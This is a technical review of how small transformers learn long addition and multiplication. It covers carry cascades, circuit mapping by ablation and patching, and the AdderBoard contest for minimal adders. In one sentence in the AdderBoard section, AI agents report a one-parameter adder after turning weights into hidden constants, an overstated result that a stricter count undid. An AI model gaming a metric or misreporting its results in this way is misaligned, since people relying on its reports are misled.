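Including 100 six-digit sums with the roughly 150,000 three-digit training sums raised six-digit accuracy to 93%, and attention then paired the digits clearly in all six columns. Removing the last MLP damaged most kinds of sum in this primed model, whereas in the original models it mainly removed the carry. A first-layer head also seemed to matter for carries in the new columns, so the primed model did not simply extend the three-digit circuit.

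Kruthoff also took the unprimed model from halfway through training and fine-tuned it on 500 six-digit sums. It reached 94% accuracy on six-digit sums and 97% on three-digit sums. The overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%, which he takes as a sign that the model needed little adjustment. This is weak evidence at best, because weights can change direction a great deal without changing in overall size. Priming worked much less well in decoders, which write one digit at a time. With 500 examples, their six-digit accuracy reached only 59%, and their three-digit accuracy got worse.

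### Long examples of a related task

Training on longer examples of related tasks can also help a model add longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models on reversed addition with up to 16 digits and on two related tasks with up to 32. One task was to add each column while ignoring carries, and the other was to mark the columns where a carry occurs. The better models trained this way could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, while models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16.

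Training on long subtraction problems improved addition beyond 16 digits, but training on copying the first of two long numbers did not. Both tasks give the model practice with distant positions, but only subtraction requires it to pair digits from the two numbers, as addition does.

The effect is fragile. Cai and colleagues trained five models on the same data from different starting weights, and some generalized to longer sums much better than others. Accuracy on 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell sharply within a single run. In experiments with other lengths, transfer was strongest when the longer task was at most about twice the length of the shorter one.

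These experiments don't show which part of addition the model lacked, because the two related tasks together supply both the column sums and the carries at the longer length. Training with each task separately could help identify the missing part. If the task that ignores carries were enough by itself, the model would only have needed practice in finding the columns.

### A missing carry rule or misread positions?

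The simplest way to separate these explanations is to remove the carries. Jelassi and colleagues trained encoders to add each column and drop the carry, so that 99 and 35 give 24. With absolute position embeddings, accuracy still fell from 100% at five digits to 5.3% at six and zero at ten. The model was almost always right on the five leftmost digits, whose positions it had trained on, but failed on the rest. Carrying alone therefore can't explain its failure on longer numbers.

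With relative positions, by contrast, the model got 78% of 20-digit sums without carries right, while a model of the same size got only 0.1% of ordinary 20-digit sums right. Carries seem to become a serious obstacle once the model can find the columns. But the comparison is not exact, because the carry-free model had 50,000 training examples and the other had 5,000.

McLeish and colleagues argue that finding the columns is harder for transformers than adding them. The best support for this comes from a control experiment by Cho and colleagues, who trained models with ordinary absolute positions but started the numbering at a random value so that every position number got some training. These models still failed on longer sums, so familiar position numbers are not enough, and success depends on the shared labels.

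*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustness* also concludes that carrying is not the main obstacle, because its models' errors did not differ significantly between cases with and without a carry. But this comparison can't rule out difficulty with cascades. In a long random sum, about 90% of the carries into a column start in the column directly below, so the average mostly reflects these easy carries.

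The results at 100 and 200 digits also don't show whether a model can handle long cascades. A model that fails on every cascade across four or more columns would still get about 99% of random 200-digit sums right, well above the 95% that Cho and colleagues required. In their main experiments and those of McLeish and colleagues, the models also wrote their answers in reverse, so they never had to look back more than one column for a carry. Adding 200-digit numbers in this format tests whether a model can repeat one step 200 times, not whether it can resolve a long cascade before writing the first digit.

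When Cho and colleagues kept the digits of all the numbers in the usual order, their one-layer models became slightly less accurate even at the trained lengths. Difficulty with long carry cascades could explain this, but a clearer test would sort the errors by cascade length and include carries that travel further than any in the training data.

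## Exact addition: three carry states and the tests of the circuit, 2024–2026

The one-layer circuit fails on 445 + 555 because it uses only three columns at a time. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) describes networks with two or more layers that add long numbers almost without error, and proposes an algorithm that the networks follow. The paper is a version of their *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, which first appeared in 2024. The study has since grown from 21 models to 46.

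### Three marks and a rule for combining them

The algorithm first gives each column a mark that depends only on its own two digits:

- carry, if they sum to 10 or more
- no carry, if they sum to 8 or less
- uncertain, if they sum to 9

It then combines the marks of neighbouring columns. It keeps the upper column's mark if that mark is definite, and replaces an uncertain one with the lower column's mark.

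| Upper column | Lower column: no carry | Lower column: uncertain | Lower column: carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | No carry | No carry | No carry |
| Uncertain | No carry | Uncertain | Carry |
| Carry | Carry | Carry | Carry |

If a run of uncertain columns extends to the units column, there is no carry, because the units column has no carry-in. The final step adds the carry-in to the column's digit sum and keeps the last digit.

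The sum 5555555555 + 4444444448 contains the longest carry cascade possible with ten-digit numbers:

| Column | Digits | Sum | Mark | Carry-in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5 + 8 | 13 | Carry | 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 9 | 5 + 4 | 9 | Uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | none | 0 | No carry | 1 | 1 |

Only the units column has a definite carry. That carry makes each of the nine uncertain columns carry too, so each receives a 1 and writes 0, and the answer is 10000000003. If the 8 is changed to a 4, all ten columns are uncertain and the answer is 09999999999, which differs in every digit. A model that writes the highest digit first must therefore distinguish the two questions from its first digit.

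### Why the columns need not be done in order

Let *m*ₖ be the mark of column *k*, and let *a* ∘ *b* be the result of combining an upper mark *a* with a lower mark *b*. The carry out of column *k* is *m*ₖ ∘ (the carry out of column *k* − 1). Applying this repeatedly gives the carry into column *k*:

*c*ₖ = *m*ₖ₋₁ ∘ *m*ₖ₋₂ ∘ … ∘ *m*₀

The first definite mark in this chain, read from the left, determines the result. The carry into a column is therefore the mark of the nearest lower column whose digits do not sum to nine.

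This also means that the grouping doesn't matter, since both (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* and *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*) give the first of the three marks that is not uncertain. Neighbouring columns can therefore be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on. Ten marks become five, then three, then two, then one, which takes four rounds instead of the nine steps needed to work up from the units.

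Designers of digital hardware have long used the same shortcut. The simplest binary adder computes each place only after the carry from the place below arrives, so the delay grows with the length of the number. A carry-lookahead adder first works out which places will produce a carry by themselves and which will only pass on an incoming carry. It then combines this information over groups of places, so a carry can skip a group. Two binary 1s correspond to the mark "carry", two 0s to "no carry", and a 1 and a 0 to "uncertain".

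Quirke and colleagues write the combining rule slightly differently, so that an uncertain column above another uncertain column gives "no carry". This works if the calculation starts at the units, because the lower mark is already settled. It would go wrong in a lookahead scheme, which might combine two uncertain columns before the columns below them are known. In 445 + 555, for example, the scheme would mark the tens and hundreds as free of carries before taking the units into account.

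A two-layer transformer can't work through ten columns one at a time before it writes the first digit, so it needs a shortcut like this. The first layer can mark many columns at once because each mark depends on only two digits. A head in the second layer could then select the nearest column with a definite mark, which no head in a one-layer model can do.

A network can also find the carry with a weighted sum instead of selecting a column. Each column below the digit counts as +1 if it produces a carry, −1 if it does not, and 0 if it is uncertain. The nearest column has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. The total is positive exactly when the nearest nonzero column is a carry, because that column outweighs all the columns below it combined. For the top digit of 5555555555 + 4444444448, the total is 1/512. This margin is small but manageable compared with that from adding up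 the raw column sums, where the weights have to fall tenfold per column and the margin can shrink to a billionth. The three carry states are therefore useful whether the network selects a column or uses a weighted sum.

### What made training succeed

Adding heads to a one-layer model had not lowered its final loss, and neither had adding more carry cascades to the training data. The smallest network that succeeded had two layers with three heads each, as two heads per layer were not enough.

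The data also mattered. Quirke and Barez had already made cascades more frequent in the training data for their one-layer model, so that about 6% of cases involved a carry through a sum-to-nine column. The model still failed on long cascades because it lacked the capacity for the calculation, which more examples could not fix.

Enriched data became useful once the model had a second layer. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of the training data with rare cases, and an earlier version of their paper reports that raising the frequency of such cases lowered the loss. Training a ten-digit model for 40,000 steps with 64 sums per step uses about 2.6 million sums. If these were sampled uniformly, only about five would contain a carry that crosses six or more columns, and a cascade through all nine would almost certainly never occur. The network would get almost no training on such cases, though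 it might still get them right if it had learned a rule that covers all lengths.

A second layer greatly improved performance. The reproduced one-layer model had a final loss of 0.094, while a two-layer model with the same number of digits and the same seed reached 0.000000016 in half as many steps and made no errors on a million test questions. Two-layer models with three heads also exceeded 99.999% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits, although their loss rose with length.

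Quirke and colleagues count a model as accurate if it makes fewer than 10 errors per million questions. By this standard, 29 of the 46 models succeed:

| Trained on | Models | Fewer than 10 errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

This standard is demanding, but meeting it does not establish that a model is exact. A model that failed on every carry across six or more columns would make only about two errors per million uniformly sampled ten-digit sums, so it would pass. The tests also included questions written by hand to cover the known rare cases and kept out of the training data. These check long carries better than another million random sums would.

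### Searching for the parts

The accuracy figures show that these models have learned to handle most cascades, but not whether they use the three-mark algorithm to do it. Quirke and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to investigate that question.

The broadest and weakest test is an automated search. For each step of the algorithm, the researchers specified which question digits it should use, which answer digits it should affect, and what ablation and PCA should show. A program then looked for individual attention heads and MLPs, each at one position in the text, that fitted the description.

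The search found all the required parts in all 15 two-layer addition models, which were trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits with different seeds and optimizers. In one six-digit model, it found the marks for columns 1 and 2 at the tens digit of the second number, and the mark for column 3 at the units digit. The marks for columns 0, 4 and 5 came at the equals sign and the plus sign that begins the answer. Every column had a mark before the model wrote its first digit. The marks did not appear in order from the units up, which does no harm if they can be combined in any order.

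A search of this kind can find only what its description includes, so it could find every listed part in a network and miss that the network connects them in some other way. A model can also have all the parts and still be inaccurate. Three of the 16 addition models miss the accuracy threshold, and only one has a single layer, so two of the two-layer models seem to have all the parts and still make too many errors.

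### Removing parts

Quirke and colleagues used ablation to find which parts of a five-digit model matter. They replaced each part's output with its average and recorded which answers went wrong. The model depended on 36 parts at nine positions, compared with 21 parts in the one-layer model.

Most of the extra parts were where the algorithm needs them, at positions before the first answer digit. Removing one head at the units digit of the second number damaged the four highest digits of the answer but left the tens and units intact. Those four are exactly the digits that a carry from the units can reach only by crossing at least one other column. The tens digit also depends on the carry from the units, but the model recomputes that carry from the question just before writing the tens.

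The two-layer model thus seems to have kept something like the one-layer circuit and added a correction for cascading carries. It still computes each digit sum and each simple carry just before it writes the digit. For the hundreds digit, it recomputes the carry from the tens column and uses the earlier result only if that carry depends on the units. The paper suggests that the model learns the simple carry early in training, which gets most sums right, and later learns to get the missing information from earlier positions.

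The PCA results also fit the account. At several heads, the states formed three clusters that matched the three marks. At others they formed only two, so those heads may pass on a settled carry instead of a mark.

Ablation and PCA are not entirely independent tests of the algorithm, because the researchers used their results to construct it. They had first tried two other hypotheses. One was that the network used the same operations as the one-layer model but had more positions in which to do them. They dropped it because the early positions did not seem to have enough useful parts. The other was that the network stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, and worked out the entire answer at the equals sign, but the model still computed digit sums at later positions. The researchers reached the final version by adjusting the proposed steps until they agreed with the experiments, so that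 agreement is only moderate support for the algorithm.

### Swapping states

Activation patching tests more specific predictions. Quirke and colleagues swapped head outputs between questions in their five-digit model. The part thought to mark the hundreds column responded to the question's hundreds digits and supplied a carry that affected the two highest answer digits. Another head responded to a carry out of the units and changed the tens digit by exactly 1, the same kind of error that Kruthoff produced by removing an MLP. The current version of the paper includes control swaps, which help distinguish the carry's effects from a general disturbance of the network.

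These results are good evidence that the marks exist and that later calculations use them, but weaker evidence for the combining step. In the proposed circuit, one head at the equals sign merges the mark of the thousands column with the results for all the columns below. The swap showed that this head depended on the two thousands digits and supplied a carry for the highest answer digit. That fits the proposal, but the swap would give the same result if the head only marked the thousands column and some other part did the merging.

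This head's place in the first layer is another reason to doubt that it does the merging, because a first-layer head can't read a mark that the network computed at another position. Either the first layer collects the raw digits of several columns at the equals sign and its MLP combines them there, or the combining happens in the second layer.

A later, direct test of the combining function found that its output changes in a step, switching abruptly between carry and no carry as the input changes. A logical rule should produce such a step, and the result is evidence against the idea that the network only makes a rough estimate of the sum. But a weighted total followed by a threshold, like the one with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ above, would also produce a step, so the test does not show how the network determines the carry.

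### Keeping only the circuit

All the tests so far change one part of a working network. A stronger test is to keep the parts on the map and ablate everything else. If the map is complete, the network should work as before.

The models retained 94% of their performance with only the mapped parts. They retained 62% under a harsher form of ablation and none with randomly chosen parts in place of the mapped ones.

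The comparison with random parts rules out the possibility that almost any selection would work. But it is a weak test, because a random selection will usually lack some of the parts that compute digit sums, and the model can't answer any problem without them. A stricter control would keep those parts and replace only the ones assigned to cascades.

A figure of 0.94 is high for a circuit in a neural network, but it leaves a good deal of exact addition unexplained, because the intact models are wrong fewer than ten times in a million. Its relevance to cascades depends on the test questions. Showing that the mapped parts are enough to handle cascades would require a separate figure for each cascade length.

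The drop to 0.62 could mean that the map is incomplete, or only that the harsher ablation gives the remaining parts inputs that did not occur in training.

### Borrowing, and which number is larger

Subtraction has the same structure as addition. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and does not if the upper digit is larger. If the two are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. Quirke and colleagues therefore define three marks for subtraction as well, with equal digits as the uncertain case. In 100000 − 000001 = 099999, the four middle columns are all uncertain, and the borrow passes through them.

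A network that can sort columns into the three carry states for addition could in principle sort them for subtraction too, by treating the subtracted digit *b* as 9 − *b*. The sum *a* + (9 − *b*) is 10 or more when *a* is larger than *b*, exactly 9 when the digits are equal, and 8 or less when *a* is smaller.

Subtraction is harder because the answer may be negative. The models write a plus or minus sign first, so they have to determine which number is larger before they write any digits. They can get this from the marks, because the first number is smaller exactly when the highest column needs to borrow, and that depends on the highest column in which the digits differ. In 5213 − 5248, the thousands and hundreds are equal and the tens digits are 1 and 4, so the result is negative. The sign plays the same role as the leading 1 in addition, but when the result is negative, the model also has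 to reverse the subtraction in every column to write the digits, which are 35 in this example.

### Reusing an addition model

Quirke and colleagues tested whether a network can reuse its addition circuit. They copied the weights of an accurate addition model into the first two layers of a larger network, and the first three heads of each layer, then trained the larger network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

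In one six-digit model, 98 parts contributed to the answers, and 48 of them had started with weights from the addition model. After training, 39 of these 48 helped with at least two of three kinds of question: addition, subtraction with a positive answer, and subtraction with a negative answer. Heads that had supplied digit sums now supplied digit differences too. For the digits 6 and 3, such a head would have to provide enough information to produce 9 (6 + 3), 3 (6 − 3) and 7 (13 − 6).

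Other heads attend to the operator in the question and to the sign at the start of the answer. The authors think the shared heads pass on the results for all three kinds of question and the MLP uses the operator and the sign to select the right one. They have not worked out how the MLP does this.

An earlier version of the study gives the number of errors per million for several of these models:

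| Digits, layers, heads | Starting weights | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 4 | Random | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 4 (three models) | From an addition model | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| 10, 3, 4 | Random | 2 | 295 |
| 10, 3, 3 | From an addition model | 6 | 7 |
| 6, 4, 4 | From an addition model; heads restored every 100 steps | 3 | 8 |
| 6, 4, 3 | From an addition model; heads and MLPs restored every 100 steps | 17 | 3,120 |

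Quirke and colleagues conclude that starting from a trained addition model improves subtraction. The table supports this only for ten digits, where errors fell from 295 to 7. With six digits, models trained from random weights did just as well. Even the ten-digit comparison is between single models that also differ in seed, number of heads and length of training.

The last two rows are more informative about reuse. When the researchers kept restoring the copied heads to their original weights, the model still learned to subtract. When they restored the MLPs as well, it subtracted much worse. The model apparently has to change how the old MLPs process the heads' output, rather than just add new parts beside a fixed addition circuit. The two models also differ in their number of heads, so this comparison is confounded too.

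The circuit of a mixed model is also harder to map, since single ablations missed about ten subtraction parts because of redundant heads. Removing everything except the mapped parts can expose such gaps. If two heads do the same job and neither is on the map, this test removes both, and the model answers incorrectly. A good score on single ablations and a poor score on this test would suggest hidden duplicates.

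### Do the models implement the algorithm?

Quirke and colleagues say that their accurate addition models share one algorithm. This claim is well supported for the first and last steps. Ablation, PCA and patching all indicate that the networks begin by sorting columns by whether they carry, and finish by computing the digit sum and adding a carry to it.

The middle step is less certain. Nobody has shown a head that selects the deciding column, the nearest one that does not sum to nine, and the paper lists this as a limitation. The evidence therefore fits several methods that start from the three marks, such as passing the carry up through the columns, picking out the deciding column, or weighing all the marks together.

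These methods would make different mistakes. If a network selects the deciding column, a sum should be easy whenever that column is close, whatever lies below it. If it weighs the marks, the hardest sums should include those where the nearest column produces a carry and no column below it does, because the lower columns bring the weighted total towards zero. For the highest digit of 9111111111 + 9111111111, the total is only 1/512, as small as in the longest cascade, even though the top column settles the carry by itself. Testing a model on such sums, with its states disturbed slightly so that even an accurate model makes errors, could help distinguish the two methods.

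Small samples also limit the evidence. The automated search covered every two-layer addition model, but some of the closer tests of the mechanism used four models, others used only one random seed, and the swaps were done in a single five-digit model. These tests show that a trained model can work this way, but the claim that all of the models do relies mainly on the search.

Networks place the marks at different positions and in different heads. Some use two heads for each digit sum and others use one. Some compute simple carries separately, while others rely on the three-way marks alone. One five-digit network, trained from a single seed, went from using 30 attention heads (counted separately at each position) after 15,000 steps to 22 after 40,000. The networks could still share an algorithm, since different circuits can carry out the same steps, but a map of one network can't be assumed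 to fit another.

The mixed models also contain at least one calculation that no exact algorithm would need. If the first digit of the question is an 8 or a 9, the answer to a subtraction is likely to be positive, and the models use this as an early guess before they have seen any other digit. Later parts of the network must correct the guess when the remaining digits contradict it. In an earlier version of the paper, the authors wrote that they could not confirm the mixed models as reliable without fully understanding their algorithm, however few errors the models made in testing.

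## How few weights addition needs

A transformer can add ten-digit numbers with far fewer parameters than the millions in the models of Quirke and colleagues. Since early 2026, a public contest called AdderBoard has tracked the lowest parameter counts. It began when its organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asked two AI coding agents to train as small a transformer as they could to add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644.

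### The rules and the record

Every AdderBoard entry must contain a self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The surrounding code must be generic, so it can't pair up the digits or keep track of carries for the model. Contestants may choose the number format, such as reversed digits or zero-padding. AdderBoard keeps one list for trained models, whose weights come from a general-purpose training algorithm, and another for hand-coded models, whose weights the designer sets directly.

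The test program runs 10,000 random pairs, which are the same for everyone because the random seed is fixed. It also runs ten fixed edge cases, including the largest values and the longest carry chains.

In the standings from about April 2026, the smallest trained model had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. They omit the 57-parameter trained model that Zarechnev (2026) had described in *MicroAdder* in March. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that the hand-coded record was 10, or 6 counting a disputed entry, and submitted a design with 5.

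| Parameters | Weights | Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Trained | Two layers, by Claude Code | 100% |
| 1,644 | Trained | Pairs of digits as single tokens, by Codex | 99.04% |
| 777 | Trained | One layer | 99.69% |
| 62 | Trained | One layer, digits placed along an arc | 100% |
| 57 | Trained | MicroAdder, one layer | 100% |
| 36 | Set by hand | Two layers, powers of ten | 100% |
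| 10 | Set by hand | One layer, one head | 100% |
| 5 | Set by hand | One layer, two heads | 100% |

### Adding with powers of ten

The 36-parameter model uses the plain format with zero-padding. It converts the digits into one large number, then writes that number out starting with the most significant digit, without ever computing a carry. Its designer, listed on AdderBoard as alexlitz, explains the model in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*.

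The model must first determine each digit's power of ten. It does this with ALiBi, which encodes position by lowering an attention score in proportion to distance. If the score falls by ln 10 per position, *e*^score falls tenfold per position. One head attends to the markers at the start of the text, at the plus sign and at the equals sign, so the first digit after a marker gets the largest weight, the next digit a tenth of that, and so on until the next marker restarts the scale.

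An ordinary softmax would spoil this, because its weights must add up to 1. If only one marker were in view, it would get a weight of 1 at any distance. The design therefore adds 1 to the denominator:

weight(*s*) = exp(*x*ₛ) / (1 + Σᵤ exp(*x*ᵤ))

Here *x*ₛ is the attention score for position *s*. The designer sets the scores near −30, so the sum in the denominator is negligible and each weight is almost exactly exp(*x*ₛ).

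The first layer's MLP can multiply two quantities, so it can multiply each digit by its power of ten. In the second layer, a head averages these products by giving equal weight to every position. Digits that the model has already written count as negative, so the average is the part of the sum still to be written, divided by the number of positions. The model divides its candidate digits by the same number, so it doesn't need to undo the division.

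The last MLP compares the amount left with each candidate digit plus one half, at the scale of the current column. The logit is minus the size of the difference, so the closest candidate wins. For 446 + 555 = 1001, the steps are:

| Answer digit | Amount left | Value for candidate 0 | Value for candidate 1 | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1001 | 500 | 1500 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
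| Tens | 1 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Units | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the units column, the two candidates are equally close, and the designer notes that the last digit needs rounding up. In this example, the carry from the units passes through two columns that sum to nine. The model needs no special step for this because the total is more than 1000.

Using so few weights requires high numerical precision. For ten-digit numbers, the first answer digit depends on whether the total is 9,999,999,999 or 10,000,000,000. The usual 32-bit floating-point format holds only about seven decimal digits and rounds both totals to the same value, so the model needs the 64-bit format.

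### A carry from the last written digit

Ganesan's five-parameter model computes carries, and the reversed format makes them easy to compute. Its input is the ten digits of the first number, a zero, the ten digits of the second number and another zero, followed by the answer so far. Digits in the same column are 11 positions apart, so a fixed sine wave with a period of 11 gives them the same position signal.

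Before the model writes an answer digit, one attention head averages the two question digits in that column. The other head averages three numbers from the previous column, which are the two question digits and the negative of the answer digit just written. If those question digits sum to *t* and the answer digit is *s*, this head outputs (*t* − *s*)/3.

If the lower column produced no carry, *s* equals *t* or *t* + 1, and the result is 0 or −1/3. If it produced a carry, *s* is ten lower, and the result is 10/3 or 3. A steep threshold at 1.5 separates the two cases. Any reversed-format model can use this same comparison of a column's sum with its written digit.

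The model then gives each candidate digit *d* the logit

cos(2π(*t*′ + *c* − *d*)/10)

where *t*′ is the digit sum of the current column and *c* is the carry-in. The cosine is largest when *t*′ + *c* − *d* is a multiple of 10, so the model never has to subtract ten from a total. For 5 + 5, candidate 0 gets a logit of 1, the maximum.

The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, the factor that turns the first head's average into a sum, the carry threshold, and two numbers that sharpen the attention and the threshold. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the model from the contest rules in eight minutes. Because the two carry cases are 3 units apart, this design needs much less precision than one that holds the whole sum in a single number.

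### MicroAdder

MicroAdder learns all 57 of its parameters from random starting values. It also writes the units first, but it uses only one attention head. Its vectors have five entries, two for the digit and three for its position. The head computes its attention scores from the position entries alone and copies only the digit entries.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 3 |
| Positions of the equals sign and the final carry | 6 |
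| Queries and keys | 13 |
| Output of the attention head | 10 |
| First matrix of the MLP | 10 |
| Matrix shared by three parts | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 |
| Total | 57 |

An ordinary embedding table with two parameters per digit would need 20 parameters for the ten digits. MicroAdder instead places the digits at equal steps along an arc of a circle, which takes three parameters: a radius, a starting angle and a step size. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the previous version, shows why this works for addition. One coordinate rises steadily from digit 0 to digit 9, so when attention averages two digits, that coordinate of the average encodes their sum. Two hidden units in the MLP then detect the carry. With one hidden unit, the model predicted only 60% of tokens correctly.

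Zarechnev describes the carry mechanism in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, Zarechnev claims that the model has to work out carries from the question alone because it has not yet written the earlier digits. But in the reversed format, the model has already written all the lower digits. Zarechnev later writes that the 57-parameter version passes carries along through its own answer, as Ganesan's model does. The second account is more plausible, because a single head that reads one or two columns can't follow a long chain of carries in the question.

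Zarechnev reduced a 242-parameter model to 57 parameters in twelve steps, each time training a network, finding weights that had become redundant, and removing or sharing them. The last step used one matrix for three tasks: preparing digits for the attention head, writing the MLP's result, and scoring the candidate digits. An earlier step had merged the matrices for two of these tasks. Those matrices had not looked alike at all when they were separate, but the model still learned to add with a single shared one.

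### More carries early in training

At first, only about one in ten starting seeds led to a 75-parameter model that could add. Zarechnev had made 30% of the training examples rich in carries and removed these examples once the model predicted more than 90% of tokens correctly. This created a loop in which accuracy fell without the carry-rich examples, so they were added back, and then accuracy rose and they were removed again.

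The new curriculum starts with 80% carry-rich examples and reduces their share on a fixed schedule, regardless of the model's accuracy. For the smaller versions, the share falls steadily to zero between training steps 15,000 and 45,000, according to the *MicroAdder* repository. Zarechnev tried three seeds at 74 parameters with a slower schedule, and all three succeeded.

Zarechnev reports this as a rise from about 10% to 100% of seeds. The improvement is probably real, since chance would rarely produce such a difference. But the 100% comes from only three seeds, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The share of carry-rich examples and the way they fade out both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. For the 57-parameter version, Zarechnev lists only one seed known to work.

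Quirke and colleagues enriched their data for a different reason, to teach long carry cascades in the plain format. In the reversed format, the extra examples may help mainly by putting strong pressure on a very small network to develop its carry detector early.

### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts a shared weight once and excludes fixed sine-wave position codes. MicroAdder's total therefore leaves out 10 frozen numbers, and its shared matrix adds 10 parameters although three parts of the model use it. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with the same kind of test but a stricter count that includes frozen parameters and most other stored numbers.

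The parameter count of the powers-of-ten design, which its designer calls *TinyAdder*, depends heavily on the counting rules. The code comes in versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The count of 95 includes every nonzero weight, while the count of 36 leaves out direct copies and counts repeated values once. The 9-parameter version also generates some weights with a function that produces evenly spaced numbers, which the designer admits is "pushing the rules".

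In a later session, Ganesan's agents reported a one-parameter adder after turning four of the five weights into constants in the program code. A stricter count brought the total back to five. The difference between 5 and 10 parameters may therefore depend partly on how parameters are counted, but no reasonable counting rule would eliminate the difference between 6,080 and 57.

Padding, reversed digit order and Ganesan's cosine, which has the decimal system built into it, also help the small designs, but no parameter count includes them. These choices are legitimate, but five parameters are enough only for a network whose structure already suits ten-digit addition.

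### What 99% accuracy leaves open

A model can pass at 99% without being able to carry over long distances, because long cascades of carries are rare in random sums. The ten edge cases would reveal this weakness, but a model could fail all ten and still pass, since Paradigm's contest requires only 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026) considers a model that would exploit this by combining three neighbouring columns with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and estimates that it would reach 99.5% accuracy. That is about right for individual digits, since the two lower columns both sum to nine in 1% of cases and a carry reaches them about half the time. But this error can occur at several places in a ten-digit sum, so the model would get only about 96% of whole sums right and would fail the contest. With a fourth column it would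 pass, though it would still get every longer cascade wrong.

Most of the leading entries score 100%, including on edge cases, which is better evidence that they add correctly. The designer of a hand-set model can also derive from its weights that it works on every input, provided the rounding errors are small enough. No such derivation exists for a trained model, and because the test questions are public, contestants can keep training new models until one passes.

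### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

An adder with hand-set weights proves that an architecture can represent addition, but not that training would find those weights. The designer of the 36-parameter model doubts that it would, because the very large logits would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains networks with 64-bit numbers.

Liu had similar trouble with weights in powers of ten. In theory, about ten parameters are enough, but these weights were hard to learn and some hidden units could get stuck at zero. The network that learned addition had 181 parameters and used short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring positions) instead of attention, so it would not qualify for AdderBoard. Its first block learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, so training can find this solution when the network has spare parameters.

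Zarechnev compares MicroAdder's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in hand-set models, and estimates that learning the weights takes 1.43 times as many parameters as setting them by hand. He calls the hand-set figure a "representational floor", but later designs went well below it. MicroAdder has more than eleven times as many parameters as Ganesan's model. Neither ratio isolates the effect of training, because the networks also differ in architecture and in what their parameter counts leave out. A cleaner test would train the hand-set architectures from many random starting points.

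Failing to train a model of a given size would show only that the training methods used don't work at that size. Sharing one set of normalisation weights ruined MicroAdder's accuracy when it had 170 parameters but worked when it had 74. Several early contestants saw accuracy collapse in trained models below about 800 parameters, but by March 2026 Zarechnev had successfully trained one with 57.

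## Long multiplication: early failures and the first remedies, 2023–2024

An adder can work with five parameters partly because each column carries only a 0 or a 1 to the next, but when two four-digit numbers are multiplied, a carry can reach 35. The first studies of long multiplication, in 2023, mostly reported failures. A year later, a small transformer learned to multiply five-digit numbers without training on any written intermediate steps.

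### Columns that add several products

Let *a*ᵢ be the first number's digit in column *i* and *b*ⱼ the second number's digit in column *j*. Their partial product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ belongs in column *i* + *j*, just as tens times hundreds gives thousands. If *c*ₖ is the carry-in of column *k* and *s*ₖ its answer digit, then

column sum: *t*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*

running column value: *v*ₖ = *t*ₖ + *c*ₖ

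answer digit: *s*ₖ = *v*ₖ mod 10

carry passed up: *c*ₖ₊₁ = ⌊*v*ₖ / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and *c*₀ = 0. As Bai and colleagues point out, the running column value is all one needs to get both the answer digit and the next carry. The largest product of two four-digit numbers, 9999 × 9999 = 99980001, goes like this:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry-in | Running column value | Answer digit | Carry passed up |
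|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 162 | 8 | 170 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 243 | 17 | 260 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 324 | 26 | 350 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 3 | 243 | 35 | 278 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 162 | 27 | 189 | 9 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | 81 | 18 | 99 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The middle digits are the hardest. The units digit depends on a single partial product, while column 3 adds four, and its carry-in depends on the six in the lower columns. If any of the four is off by 1, the answer digit is wrong.

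The highest digit depends in principle on all sixteen partial products, but most of them have little effect on it. The ten in columns 0 to 3 add up to at most 350,001, while one step in the highest digit is worth 10,000,000. The leading digits of the two numbers therefore usually determine the highest digit of the product.

### Computation graphs and familiar fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described long multiplication as a computation graph. Each node is a value in the calculation, such as a digit, a partial product or a carry, and arrows show which values produce which others. Longer numbers make the graph deeper, with more steps in a row, and wider, with more values to track at once. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

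They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers without written steps. The largest problems multiplied two three-digit numbers, or a four-digit number by a two-digit one. The model did well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. A version trained to write out its steps also failed beyond its training range. Continuing the answer-only training for about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

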